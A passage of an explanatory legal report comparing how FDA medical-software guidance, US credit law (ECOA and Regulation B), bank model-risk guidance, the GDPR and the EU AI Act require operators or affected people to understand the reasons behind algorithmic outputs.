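The FDA does not treat software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as meeting the fourth condition, however good its disclosures are, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency also considers the software's level of automation because of automation bias, which it expects to increase when people have to act urgently.

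The guidance does not define "time-sensitive" in hours, so a developer with a seven-day forecast has to guess whether the term applies. The FDA does not intend to regulate a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, or one that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. The cardiovascular program becomes a device if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

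The previous version of the guidance, from September 2022, was stricter in a different respect. McCarty (2026) wrote in *FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance* that it "set a dismal record for pushback". Developers complained that its conditions were nearly impossible to meet. Much of the difficulty came from the third condition, because the FDA did not count a single specific output, such as one treatment or a risk score, as a "recommendation", even when only one answer was sensible.

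Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* lists the acceptance of single recommendations as one of the main changes. A specific output still formally fails the third condition, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The FDA also moved time-critical decisions from the third condition to the fourth. According to the National Law Review, at least one passage still placed them under the third, perhaps by oversight. The FDA deleted a reference to such decisions when it reissued the guidance on 29 January, presumably to correct the inconsistency.

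These changes did not make the fourth condition easier to meet. A program may now give a single answer, but the clinician must still be able to review its basis. For some programs, the fourth condition is now the only one that rules out urgent use.

### A sepsis alert and a treatment plan

One of the FDA's examples of a device is software that analyses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, and then raises an alarm. The sepsis alert that the hospital bought for its nurses matches this example almost exactly, and better explanations would not exempt it from being a device.

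Suppose the hospital replaced the neural network with a simple score that gives one point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion, and sounds the alarm at two points. A nurse could check the score at the bedside in ten seconds, but the software would still be a device because the alarm supports a time-critical decision. The exclusion of time-critical decisions works much like a rule in Kaplow's sense, easy to apply but wrong in some cases. Without it, the FDA and developers would have to argue over how many seconds a nurse needs for each alarm.

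Independent review is much more likely to work when software helps with planning that isn't urgent. In one of the FDA's examples, software drafts a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment, based on the diagnosis, other illnesses, age, sex and the patient's preferences. A clinician then revises and finalises the plan. The FDA does not intend to regulate this software, but it would count as a device if it also analysed brain scans, even though the clinician would have as much time as before and might understand the tool equally well.

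Now suppose the developer replaces a program that follows a guideline with a neural network trained on old patient records, and the neurologist has two weeks to consider each plan. The developer discloses the inputs, the data, the validation results and the key variables. This version would probably be unregulated too. The neurologist can check the doses, look for interactions and reject a drug that the patient has tolerated badly. But she cannot find out whether the network recommends a drug because it helped similar patients or because one large hospital used to prescribe it to almost everyone. She can therefore review the plan thoroughly, but even with more time she could review only part of its basis.

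### The device route

The developer of a device has to show that it is reasonably safe and effective or, for many products, substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For a sepsis alert, the most important evidence is how often it is right. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and the alert detects 16 of them but also goes off for 98 of the other 980. Only 16 of its 114 alarms, or 14%, would be correct.

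Evidence about the operators comes from human factors validation, which tests whether people can use a device safely. The FDA described the method in its 2016 guidance on human factors. The developer first identifies the critical tasks, in which a mistake could cause serious harm. It then recruits people who resemble the intended users, gives them the training real users would receive, and watches them perform the tasks in realistic conditions. Testers also ask questions, such as what a warning means, because they cannot observe understanding directly. When a participant makes a mistake, the testers investigate the cause, and the developer considers whether a better design would reduce the risk.

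For the sepsis alert, testers could check whether nurses notice the alarm, know that it is not a diagnosis, and realise when the software has stopped receiving laboratory results. This comes closer to testing operator comprehension than anything in the exemption does.

At least 15 people from each group of users customarily take part in testing, so a product for both nurses and doctors needs at least 30. The FDA's rationale draws on a 2003 experiment by the usability researcher Laura Faulkner, who had 60 people use timesheet software and then drew random samples from the results. Samples of five people revealed about 85% of the known problems on average, but only 55% in the worst case. Samples of 15 revealed 97% on average and never less than 90%, and larger samples added little.

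How well 15 people do depends on how common a problem is. If it affects a share p of users, the probability that at least one of 15 participants encounters it is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁵.

A test with 15 participants has a 96% chance of revealing a problem that affects one user in five, 79% for one in ten, and only 14% for one in a hundred. If all 15 perform a task correctly, the same calculation used for weapons trials without failures applies, and the developer can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 18% of users would get it wrong. The test is good at finding common design flaws, but it cannot show that nearly all nurses understand the alert. The FDA does not set a numerical pass mark.

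The FDA is still deciding what evidence to require for generative AI. In August, it issued a discussion paper asking for comments on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper assesses risk by how independently a device acts and how consequential an incorrect output would be. Neither factor measures whether the operator understands the device, though a clinician who cannot judge an output is unlikely to catch a mistake.

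The European Union has no exemption for software that a clinician can review. Under its Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is a device, and Rule 11 puts it in a higher risk class if a wrong decision could do more harm. Annex I requires manufacturers of all devices to reduce the risk of use errors as far as possible, taking account of users' knowledge, experience and training, and to write instructions in terms that the intended user readily understands.

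Manufacturers usually demonstrate usability by following the international standard IEC 62366-1, which includes a final evaluation with users but does not specify how many. For most decision software, an independent "notified body" checks the manufacturer's evidence before sale. These duties ensure that a nurse can follow the manual, but they do not entitle her to know why a particular alarm went off.

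### The label for predictive tools

American hospitals currently have another source of information through rules on electronic health records, but they are about to lose it. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification program for record software. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users access to 31 "source attributes", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These include the tool's developer, funder, intended use, training data, and performance.

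Users must be able to reach a plain-language description of a predictive tool on the screen or through a link (HIMSS, *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet*, 2024). The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared this description to a nutrition label. The requirement applies whether or not the FDA regulates the tool as a device.

From 28 December 2026, ONC's HTI-5 rule removes the source attributes and developers' duty to manage the tools' risks. ONC had planned to cut 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria, but the final rule cuts only 14, according to Vaidya (2026), *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. When ONC proposed removing the source attributes, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*.

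In the final rule, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels during care. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of commenters on the label opposed its removal, and that some replied that its real readers were the hospital teams that buy and oversee software. Both sides may be right, since the label is of little use to a nurse at the bedside but valuable to a hospital choosing an alert. From 28 December, hospitals will have to ask for the information in the purchase contract, and a small hospital may lack the bargaining power to get it.

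Nonalgorithmic also argues that for the many tools outside FDA review, the only remaining federal protection is a rule against discrimination. This is slightly overstated, because a developer that relies on the FDA exemption must still enable clinicians to review the basis of its recommendations, and the guidance recommends disclosing much of the same information. But the guidance is not binding, and the FDA does not check the disclosures before the software reaches a hospital.

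### Who understands what, and who checks

| Question | FDA exemption | US device route | EU device rules | Source attributes, until 28 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must understand? | The health care professional | Each group of intended users | The intended user | Users of certified record software |
| What? | The basis of the recommendation | How to perform the critical tasks safely | How to use the device safely | The tool's origin, purpose, data and performance |
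| How well? | Enough not to rely primarily on the software | Enough to keep the remaining risk acceptable | "Readily", for the instructions | No level, only plain language |
| When? | Before a decision that is not urgent | In tests before sale, and then in use | From first use, with the instructions at hand | Whenever a user opens the description |
| What proof? | The developer's own assessment, sometimes with usability tests | Observation of about 15 people per group | A usability evaluation, and for most software a notified body's check | Certification of the record software |

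The exemption comes closest to requiring that an operator understand the reasons for an output, but it also has the weakest proof that operators do. A developer could strengthen that proof by recording how often clinicians depart from the software's recommendations.

Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, has produced such figures in a pilot that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports, based on records the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit, that the AI in Texas approved 62% of requests. After clinicians reviewed the cases, 84% were approved, so they had reversed more than half of the decisions not to approve. These were coverage decisions, and the figures do not show whether the reviewers understood the AI, but they do show that the reviewers did not simply follow it when it withheld approval. The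 fourth condition is meant to secure that kind of independence, but developers of exempt software do not have to collect such figures.

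## Specific reasons in credit regulation

When an American lender refuses an application for credit, it must give the applicant specific reasons, or notice of the right to obtain them, whatever method it used to decide. Congress added this duty in 1976 to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a law against discrimination in lending. The developer of a medical program can still sell it as a device if clinicians cannot review the basis of its recommendations, but a lender has no such alternative. The lender owes the duty to the applicant, who never sees the system, but it cannot give correct reasons without knowing what its own model did.

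### What a refusal notice must contain

Section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses credit, its statement of reasons must be specific and give the "principal reason(s)". The lender cannot write only that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

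The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer finance, maintains an official commentary on the regulation. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must include any factor, such as the age of a car, that was a principal reason, even if an applicant would not see how it relates to repayment. The commentary sets no maximum number of reasons but suggests that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

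The reasons a lender gives must be the ones that actually led to its decision, a requirement that the FDA's guidance on medical software never quite imposes. A bank that rejected an applicant because of their postcode cannot cite their debts instead, even if the debts would have justified the rejection. The explanation can still be very shallow. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can cite "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. It also doesn't have to know why people who have just moved house repay less often, or whether they do.

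A separate statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), covers credit scores. A lender that uses a score in refusing an applicant must disclose the score and up to four "key factors" that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent enquiries. Unlike the reasons under Regulation B, the lender must list these factors in order of their effect on the score.

Under the commentary, a lender cannot substitute the key factors behind a credit score for the ECOA reasons for its decision, or the reverse. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant has just lost her job. The key factors in her score might be high card balances and a late payment two years ago, which would be accurate but would not be the reason for the refusal.

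### How the duty reaches the lender's staff

To write an accurate notice, a bank has to know which inputs lowered the applicant's score the most. A bank that refuses thousands of people a month cannot work this out by hand, so it needs software that produces a short list of reasons for each refusal, and people who can check that software against the model. If the bank cannot get reliable reasons from a model, it has to use a simpler one to comply with the law. The duty to inform applicants therefore requires banks, in effect, to design or at least choose a system that somebody can interpret.

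That person is usually a specialist, who may work for the company that supplied the model. The loan officer who operates the system can read the reasons off a screen and pass them on. Her employer complies if the reasons are correct, even if she does not understand how the software produced them.

When an officer makes the decision herself, in what the commentary calls a judgmental system, the reasons must relate to the factors she actually reviewed. Many lenders combine a score with a human review, and the reasons must then come from the stage that the applicant failed. If an applicant passes the score but the officer refuses her, the notice must give the officer's reasons, even if the model scored the same facts. If the score falls in a grey band and the officer refuses after reviewing the file, the notice must give reasons from both stages.

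These rules assume that people and models handle separate stages. Suppose a language model condenses a 60-page application into half a page, and the officer refuses the loan after reading only the summary. The factors she reviewed are those in the summary, but the refusal may have depended on something the model left out, such as a letter explaining a missed payment. She cannot list an omission she doesn't know about, and the commentary has no category for decisions based on a model's summary.

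### One applicant, two correct answers

Even a simple points system can produce more than one lawful set of reasons. Suppose a lender uses the formula

score = income in thousands of dollars + 5 × years of credit history

and approves anyone with at least 63 points. An applicant with an income of $30,000 and two years of history has 30 + 10 = 40 points, so the lender refuses her.

The commentary describes two methods of selecting reasons. Both identify the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. One uses the average for all applicants, and the other the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark.

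| | Income points | History points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This applicant (30 and 2 years) | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| All applicants, on average (50 and 5 years) | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Applicants who just passed, on average (35 and 6 years) | 35 | 30 | 65 |
| Her shortfall against all applicants | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Her shortfall against those who just passed | 5 | 20 | 25 |

The rejected applicant scored lower than a typical applicant mainly because of her income. Her short credit history is the main reason she scored lower than people who barely got a loan, and income hardly matters in that comparison. Both explanations are correct, but the second is probably more useful to someone who wants to try again.

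If a model has only two factors, the lender could list both, in any order, because Regulation B does not prescribe one. The choice of method matters more when a model has 40 factors and the notice has room for only four, because it can determine whether income appears at all. The commentary also accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either method. Because the two methods can produce different lists, a lender has considerable freedom and could, for example, run both and send the list less likely to provoke a complaint.

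If the applicant's value for factor i is xᵢ, the comparison group's average is aᵢ and each unit is worth wᵢ points, her shortfall on that factor is wᵢ(aᵢ − xᵢ). Both methods rely on the fact that these shortfalls add up exactly to the gap between her total score and the group's average total, 35 or 25 points here, so each missing point can be attributed to one factor.

That stops being true once factors interact. Suppose the lender deducts a further 20 points from anyone who has both an income below $40,000 and less than three years of history. The applicant could avoid the whole deduction by earning more or by waiting a year, and nothing in the model assigns the 20 points to one factor rather than the other. Shapley values, a widely used form of feature attribution, would assign ten points to each, but this split is a convention. A neural network with hundreds of inputs may contain many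 such interactions.

### Whether the CFPB's circulars still stand

The CFPB addressed complex models in two circulars and has since withdrawn both. *Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that a lender cannot excuse a missing or inaccurate statement of reasons by claiming that its technology is too opaque to understand. In a footnote, the CFPB (2022) added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models". No American regulator has come closer to requiring lenders to test whether explanations are faithful to the model.

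The agency's other circular, released in September 2023, dealt with vague reasons. The CFPB (2024) gave the example of an algorithm refusing someone credit because of her chosen profession. The lender would probably break the law by writing "insufficient projected income", even if it believed that the profession mattered because of future earnings. Likewise, a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops would probably have to give details such as the type of shop or the goods, rather than just "purchasing history".

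The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 guidance documents that the agency withdrew together. According to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault, the agency reasoned that even lawful guidance should be withdrawn, and reinstated only if it is necessary to reduce the burden of compliance. The agency could therefore withdraw the circulars without finding fault with their reading of ECOA.

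The withdrawal probably changed little about what lenders must do. The circulars were policy statements and imposed no legal requirements of their own. The statute and Regulation B contain no exception for complicated models, and a court could reach the 2022 circular's conclusion from their text alone. Regulation B's commentary still bars a lender from ticking the closest item on a sample form when that item is not the factor the lender used.

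The footnote on validation is gone, along with the agency's public commitment to enforce this reading. State attorneys general, other federal agencies and applicants can still enforce the Act. Lenders also still have a practical reason to test their methods. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026), a factsheet from a research organisation, lists steps for adapting notices to machine learning, including validating that particular explanation techniques are reliable in the context where a lender uses them.

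### The 2026 amendment of Regulation B

A year after withdrawing the circulars, the CFPB amended the regulation itself. It published the amendment on 22 April 2026, to take effect on 21 July, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The amendment kept the duty to give reasons. The National Consumer Law Center's analysis, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, lists section 1002.9 among the parts left unchanged, and the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* still includes notices of adverse action among the regulation's topics.

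The amendment reduces what an applicant can do with a reason once she has it. It removed the "effects test", under which a neutral practice could count as discrimination if it disadvantaged a protected group more than others without sufficient business need. Suppose an accurate notice names the applicant's profession, and nearly everyone in that profession is a woman. Before July, she might have used the notice to begin a federal claim based on the effect alone. Now she must show that the lender intended to disadvantage women, for example by deliberately using the profession as a stand-in for sex. NCLC disputes that the agency can narrow the statute this way, and the National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the rule.

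A second rule, of 1 May, concerns the data that lenders report on small-business loans. According to the CFPB, it eliminated the reporting of reasons for denial. Businesses denied a loan keep their rights under section 1002.9, but the agency will have less information for identifying lenders whose stated reasons look suspicious.

*What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that, from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or an account, and let them correct mistakes. This should help applicants whose files contain somebody else's debts. However, this is a duty of transparency, and a long list of data does not show which items mattered to the decision.

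### Guidance for banks on managing models

Regulation B covers what a lender tells the applicant. Bank supervisors also want banks to understand their models, because a bad model can lose the bank money. From 2011, the main American document on the subject was SR 11-7, a letter from the Federal Reserve to the banks it supervises. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

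The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* sensibly advises banks to understand their models. It says effective use "depends on a clear understanding of a model's limitations", and that objective experts should have the skill, independence and standing to challenge the model. A bank that buys a model should understand its design, data and performance, even if the supplier keeps the code secret. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, the guidance suggests "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models, so a bank could choose the comparison and do no interpretability work.

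The new guidance does not bind banks. It states that it does not set "enforceable standards" and that ignoring it will not lead to supervisory criticism, though supervisors may still act against violations of law and unsafe practices. The old guidance was also formally non-binding, but Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that it repeatedly referred to "supervisory expectations" and called for a review of each model at least once a year. The new guidance sets no review interval and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

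Generative and agentic AI are outside its scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers a conventional neural network that scores applicants, but not a language model that reads the file and recommends a refusal. Regulation B applies to both, so the gap affects how a bank prepares to meet its duty to the applicant, but not the duty itself.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, including an appendix on compliance (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). In the autumn it partly filled the gap for newer systems with a framework for bank examiners (OCC, 2026). The framework is mainly relevant to generative and agentic systems, including those used in credit decisions, which it calls "Super Intelligence" in line with the administration's new name for AI. It bases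 the level of risk less on technical sophistication than on the consequences of a failure, the power a bank hands over and the degree of human oversight, and it suggests that controls could become stricter as those consequences grow. By that measure, a simple program that can move money may be riskier than an advanced one that drafts internal memos. This is reasonable for operational risk, but it would not identify the model whose refusals are hardest to explain.

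### Explanation rights in the European Union

The relevant European rules govern the processing of personal data. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If such a decision is allowed because it is necessary for a contract or the person consented, that person can obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), people subject to such decisions can also request "meaningful information about the logic involved" from the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data.

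In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself a decision based "solely" on automated processing under the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The case arose after a refused borrower asked SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, how it had calculated the borrower's score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but treated the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. The court reasoned that if only the bank's decision counted, the bureau would owe no explanation, and the bank could not give one because it did not have the model.

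The judgment puts the duty on the organisation best able to fulfil it, whereas Regulation B in the United States obliges the lender to give reasons even when it bought the model. Under the judgment, a company also cannot avoid Article 22 by putting a loan officer at the end of the process if that officer almost always follows the score.

The court ruled on what the explanation must contain in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority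 or a court, which balances the competing interests case by case.

One option the court suggested was to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Under the version of the formula without the extra deduction, the lender could tell the applicant with 40 points that an income of $53,000, or seven years of credit history, would have got her the loan. This avoids the choice between two averages, but the lender still has to choose which changes to mention, because an income of $40,000 with five years of history would also have been enough, as would many other combinations.

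Of the credit rules discussed here, the new Consumer Credit Directive comes closest to requiring the operator to understand the system, though only for the loans it covers. Member states have to apply it from 20 November 2026. Whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a human makes the final decision, Article 18 lets the consumer request human intervention. This includes a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, its logic and risks, and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give her own view and ask for a review. Because the explanation is part of the human intervention, someone at the lender presumably has to be able to give it and answer follow-up questions, which an employee who can only read out reason codes would struggle to do.

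Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR to make clear that a fully automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. It also proposed letting controllers refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. Article 15(1)(h) would keep its wording, but a lender might try to use the second change to withhold information from a rejected applicant who wants it for a lawsuit.

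### Disputes about inadequate reasons

The leading American case, *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), predates machine learning in banking. A lender refused to finance a car and told the applicant that his "credit references are insufficient". Its actual concerns were that his credit history was short and that he had never had a loan of a comparable size. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit held that the phrase did not convey these concerns. The lender knew its reasons but had picked a poor phrase from a form.

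Recent American cases have tended to combine complaints about the reasons lenders give for refusing credit with other complaints. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle the Massachusetts attorney general's allegations about its automated underwriting. The state alleged that Earnest's refusal notices were inaccurate, but its main concern was discrimination. The CFPB also cited a 2008 Federal Trade Commission complaint about deceptive marketing, not refusal notices, which alleged that the lender CompuCredit limited customers' credit because they had used pawn shops and nightclubs.

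German regulators have fined financial companies solely for failing to explain automated decisions. In 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 after its software rejected a credit card application from a customer with a good credit score and a high income. When he asked why, the bank gave him only general information about its scoring. In September 2025 Hamburg's authority fined another financial company €492,000 for failing to adequately explain automated refusals to several customers with good credit.

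In both German cases, the customers had reason to be suspicious because the refusals contradicted what they knew about their finances. A wrong but plausible reason is much harder to detect. If a notice cites "length of credit history" and the applicant is 24, she will probably believe it, even if her postcode led to the refusal. Regulation B excuses inadvertent clerical, mechanical or electronic errors, but if someone noticed that a lender's explanation method was systematically wrong, the lender would have difficulty arguing that this exception applied.

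### What each rule asks of lenders

| Question | Regulation B | US model guidance | GDPR | Consumer Credit Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must understand? | The applicant, and therefore someone working for the lender or its supplier | The bank's developers, validators and users | The person concerned, and therefore the controller | The consumer, and in practice the employee who explains |
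| What? | The principal factors behind one refusal | The model's design, limits and performance | The procedure and principles applied to that person's data | The assessment, its logic and its effect on the decision |
| How well? | Specifically and accurately, but not how or why a factor counted | In proportion to the model's risk | Enough for the information to be "meaningful" | The explanation must be "clear and comprehensible" |
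| When? | Within 30 days of a complete application, or of a later request for reasons | Usually before first use, then during use | On request, normally within a month | On request, after the assessment |
| What proof? | The notice and the lender's records | The bank's own validation | The answer given, and disclosure to an authority or court in a dispute | The explanation and, on request, a review by the lender |

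An outsider can check Regulation B's central requirement by calculation, which is an advantage over the duties in weapons law and medical software. Lenders must generally keep consumer applications and the reasons they gave for 25 months. An examiner with access to the model could take a sample of refusals, replace each factor in turn with its average value, and see whether replacing the factors cited in the notice raises the score the most. The examiner would first have to choose whose average to use, because a notice that cites income and one that cites credit history may both be right, depending on the average.

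## Sufficient transparency in the EU AI Act

American credit law covers one kind of decision, so its drafters could specify what a correct explanation contains. The EU AI Act applies the same requirements to high-risk systems in hiring, policing, education, credit and medicine. Its articles on comprehensibility use words such as "sufficiently" and "appropriate" and leave most of the detail to technical standards that are still unfinished.

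An AI system can be high-risk under either of two annexes to the Act. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Annex I lists EU product laws, and a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment. The hospital's sepsis alert would usually be high-risk as a medical device.

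### Who owes what to whom

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that their operation is "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers have this duty to deployers, such as hospitals or employers, and the article does not mention the individual operating the system.

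The provider must also supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its level of accuracy and the metric used to measure it, foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, and the human oversight measures. They must include two further items only "where applicable": the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output, and information that enables deployers to interpret the output.

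The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can, "as appropriate and proportionate", properly understand its relevant capacities and limitations and monitor it, remain aware of automation bias, correctly interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The article requires only awareness of automation bias, so a provider could comply by putting a warning on the screen, even if overseers went on accepting every suggestion. The word "correctly" is more promising because it implies that an interpretation can be wrong and that someone could test for this, though the article does not require such a test.

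Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and support them (European Commission, *Article 26*). They must also follow the system's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. RTR's *Deployer obligations* explains that providers are responsible for the basic oversight tools and deployers for choosing the people who oversee the system. If a trained employee cannot understand the provider's dashboard, each company can therefore blame the other.

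Article 4 applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems, high-risk or not, but since July it has required only measures to support AI literacy.

Article 86 gives people the right to ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision if the deployer based it on the output of an Annex III system and it has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the explanations must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

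None of these articles sets a measurable threshold for understanding. They use words such as "sufficiently", "properly", "correctly" and "necessary", which are standards in Kaplow's sense. The figures an inspector could check concern other things, such as the six months of logs. Article 14 also generally requires two people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification before the deployer acts on it. The provider must state an accuracy figure, but it chooses the metric.

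### What the 2026 amendment changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the amending regulation of July 2026, replaced Article 4 but did not change the wording of Articles 13, 14, 26 and 86. It may still reduce the number of products to which Articles 13 and 14 apply, because a new paragraph in Article 2 allows the Commission to limit these requirements for products whose own sector law gives equivalent or higher protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases.

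If the Commission decided that the usability rules for medical devices were equivalent to Article 13, the sepsis alert's manufacturer might have to follow only those rules, which do not cover the reason for an alarm. Whether the two are equivalent depends on how much Article 13 requires. The amendment also moved machinery out of the Act's direct requirements. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

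The largest change was to the timetable. The requirements for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for Annex I products will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The legislature blamed the delay on late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

Systems on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so a provider that sells one copy in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies for years. If a system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

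The postponement did not include Article 86, which is in a different chapter. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026, so the right to an explanation formally exists already. It is probably of little use yet, because the EU also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and a deployer could argue that no system is high-risk until they apply. The exemption for older systems also covers "operators", which the Act defines to include deployers, so some affected persons may have to wait even longer.

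### Whether Article 13 requires an explainable system

Some lawyers and engineers read Article 13(1) as requiring the system itself to be explainable, while others read it as requiring only that the provider document the system well.

The demanding reading starts from the structure of the article, whose first paragraph covers how the provider designs and develops the system and whose second covers instructions for use. If a good manual were enough, the first paragraph would add very little. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72*, part of the Act's preamble, presents the requirement as a response to "opacity and complexity" and states that deployers should be able to "understand how the AI system works", which a table of error rates does not explain. Recital 27, which *Transparency Obligations* quotes, describes transparency as including "appropriate traceability and explainability".

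Supporters of the documentation reading can point out that deployers have to be able to interpret the output, not the model. Someone who knows that it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast can interpret that forecast without knowing any meteorology. Most of Recital 72 also concerns goals that documentation can meet, such as helping deployers choose a suitable system and informing them which uses the provider has ruled out.

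The words "where applicable" are the best textual argument that the Act does not require every high-risk system to be able to explain its output. If it did, every provider could describe that ability, and there would be no reason to require the description only for some systems. The other side can reply that the phrase qualifies only the contents of the manual, not the design duty in the first paragraph. That reply works for the information that helps deployers interpret the output, since some outputs need no commentary. It works less well for the system's explanatory capabilities, because even the provider of a short decision tree could easily state that people can read the tree, which helps to explain its output.

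The second sentence of Article 13(1) ties the "type and degree" of transparency to the duties in Section 3 of the same chapter. Section 3 includes the deployer's duty to appoint competent overseers, but not the duty to explain individual decisions, which is in Article 86. On the text alone, therefore, a provider does not have to design a system so that an employer can explain a decision to a rejected applicant.

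*Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2025) concludes that documentation of a system's characteristics, capabilities and limitations can generally satisfy the requirement on interpreting output. It suggests that sector-specific guidance could identify uses that need an intrinsically interpretable model or post-hoc explanations. Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems at Regensburg, wrote the paper for a think tank, as part of a project that received support or input from Amazon and Microsoft, among others, though the views are his own.

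The 2026 amendment is hard to reconcile with the strictest version of the demanding reading, which requires that somebody be able to follow the model's computation. The amendment added a list of the kinds of AI that independent assessors can apply to certify, and one entry covers generative AI, including systems built on general-purpose models. If Article 13 required that people be able to follow the computation, hardly any of these systems could pass, and the entry would be almost pointless.

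A weaker version is more convincing. Sometimes a deployer needs information about the individual case to use an output appropriately, and a manual written in advance cannot contain it. The provider would then have to build in a feature that supplies this information. AAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, is compatible with this view because it treats explanation techniques as contributing to a transparent system, not as sufficient to define one. It is still unclear which uses need case-by-case information, and courts are unlikely to settle this soon because no provider can breach Article 13 before December 2027.

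### Conformity assessment and fines

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which the Act defines as "the process of demonstrating" whether the system meets the requirements (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Within Annex III, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. For the other uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system. It therefore decides whether the system is sufficiently transparent, records its reasoning in the technical documentation, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. Annex I products follow the procedure in their sector law, which for most medical software requires assessment by a notified body.

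The technical documentation must include an assessment of the measures that deployers need to interpret the output. An inspector who doubts a system's transparency would probably start with this assessment. National market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation, the training data and, under stricter conditions, the source code. They can order a provider to correct a system or take it off the market.

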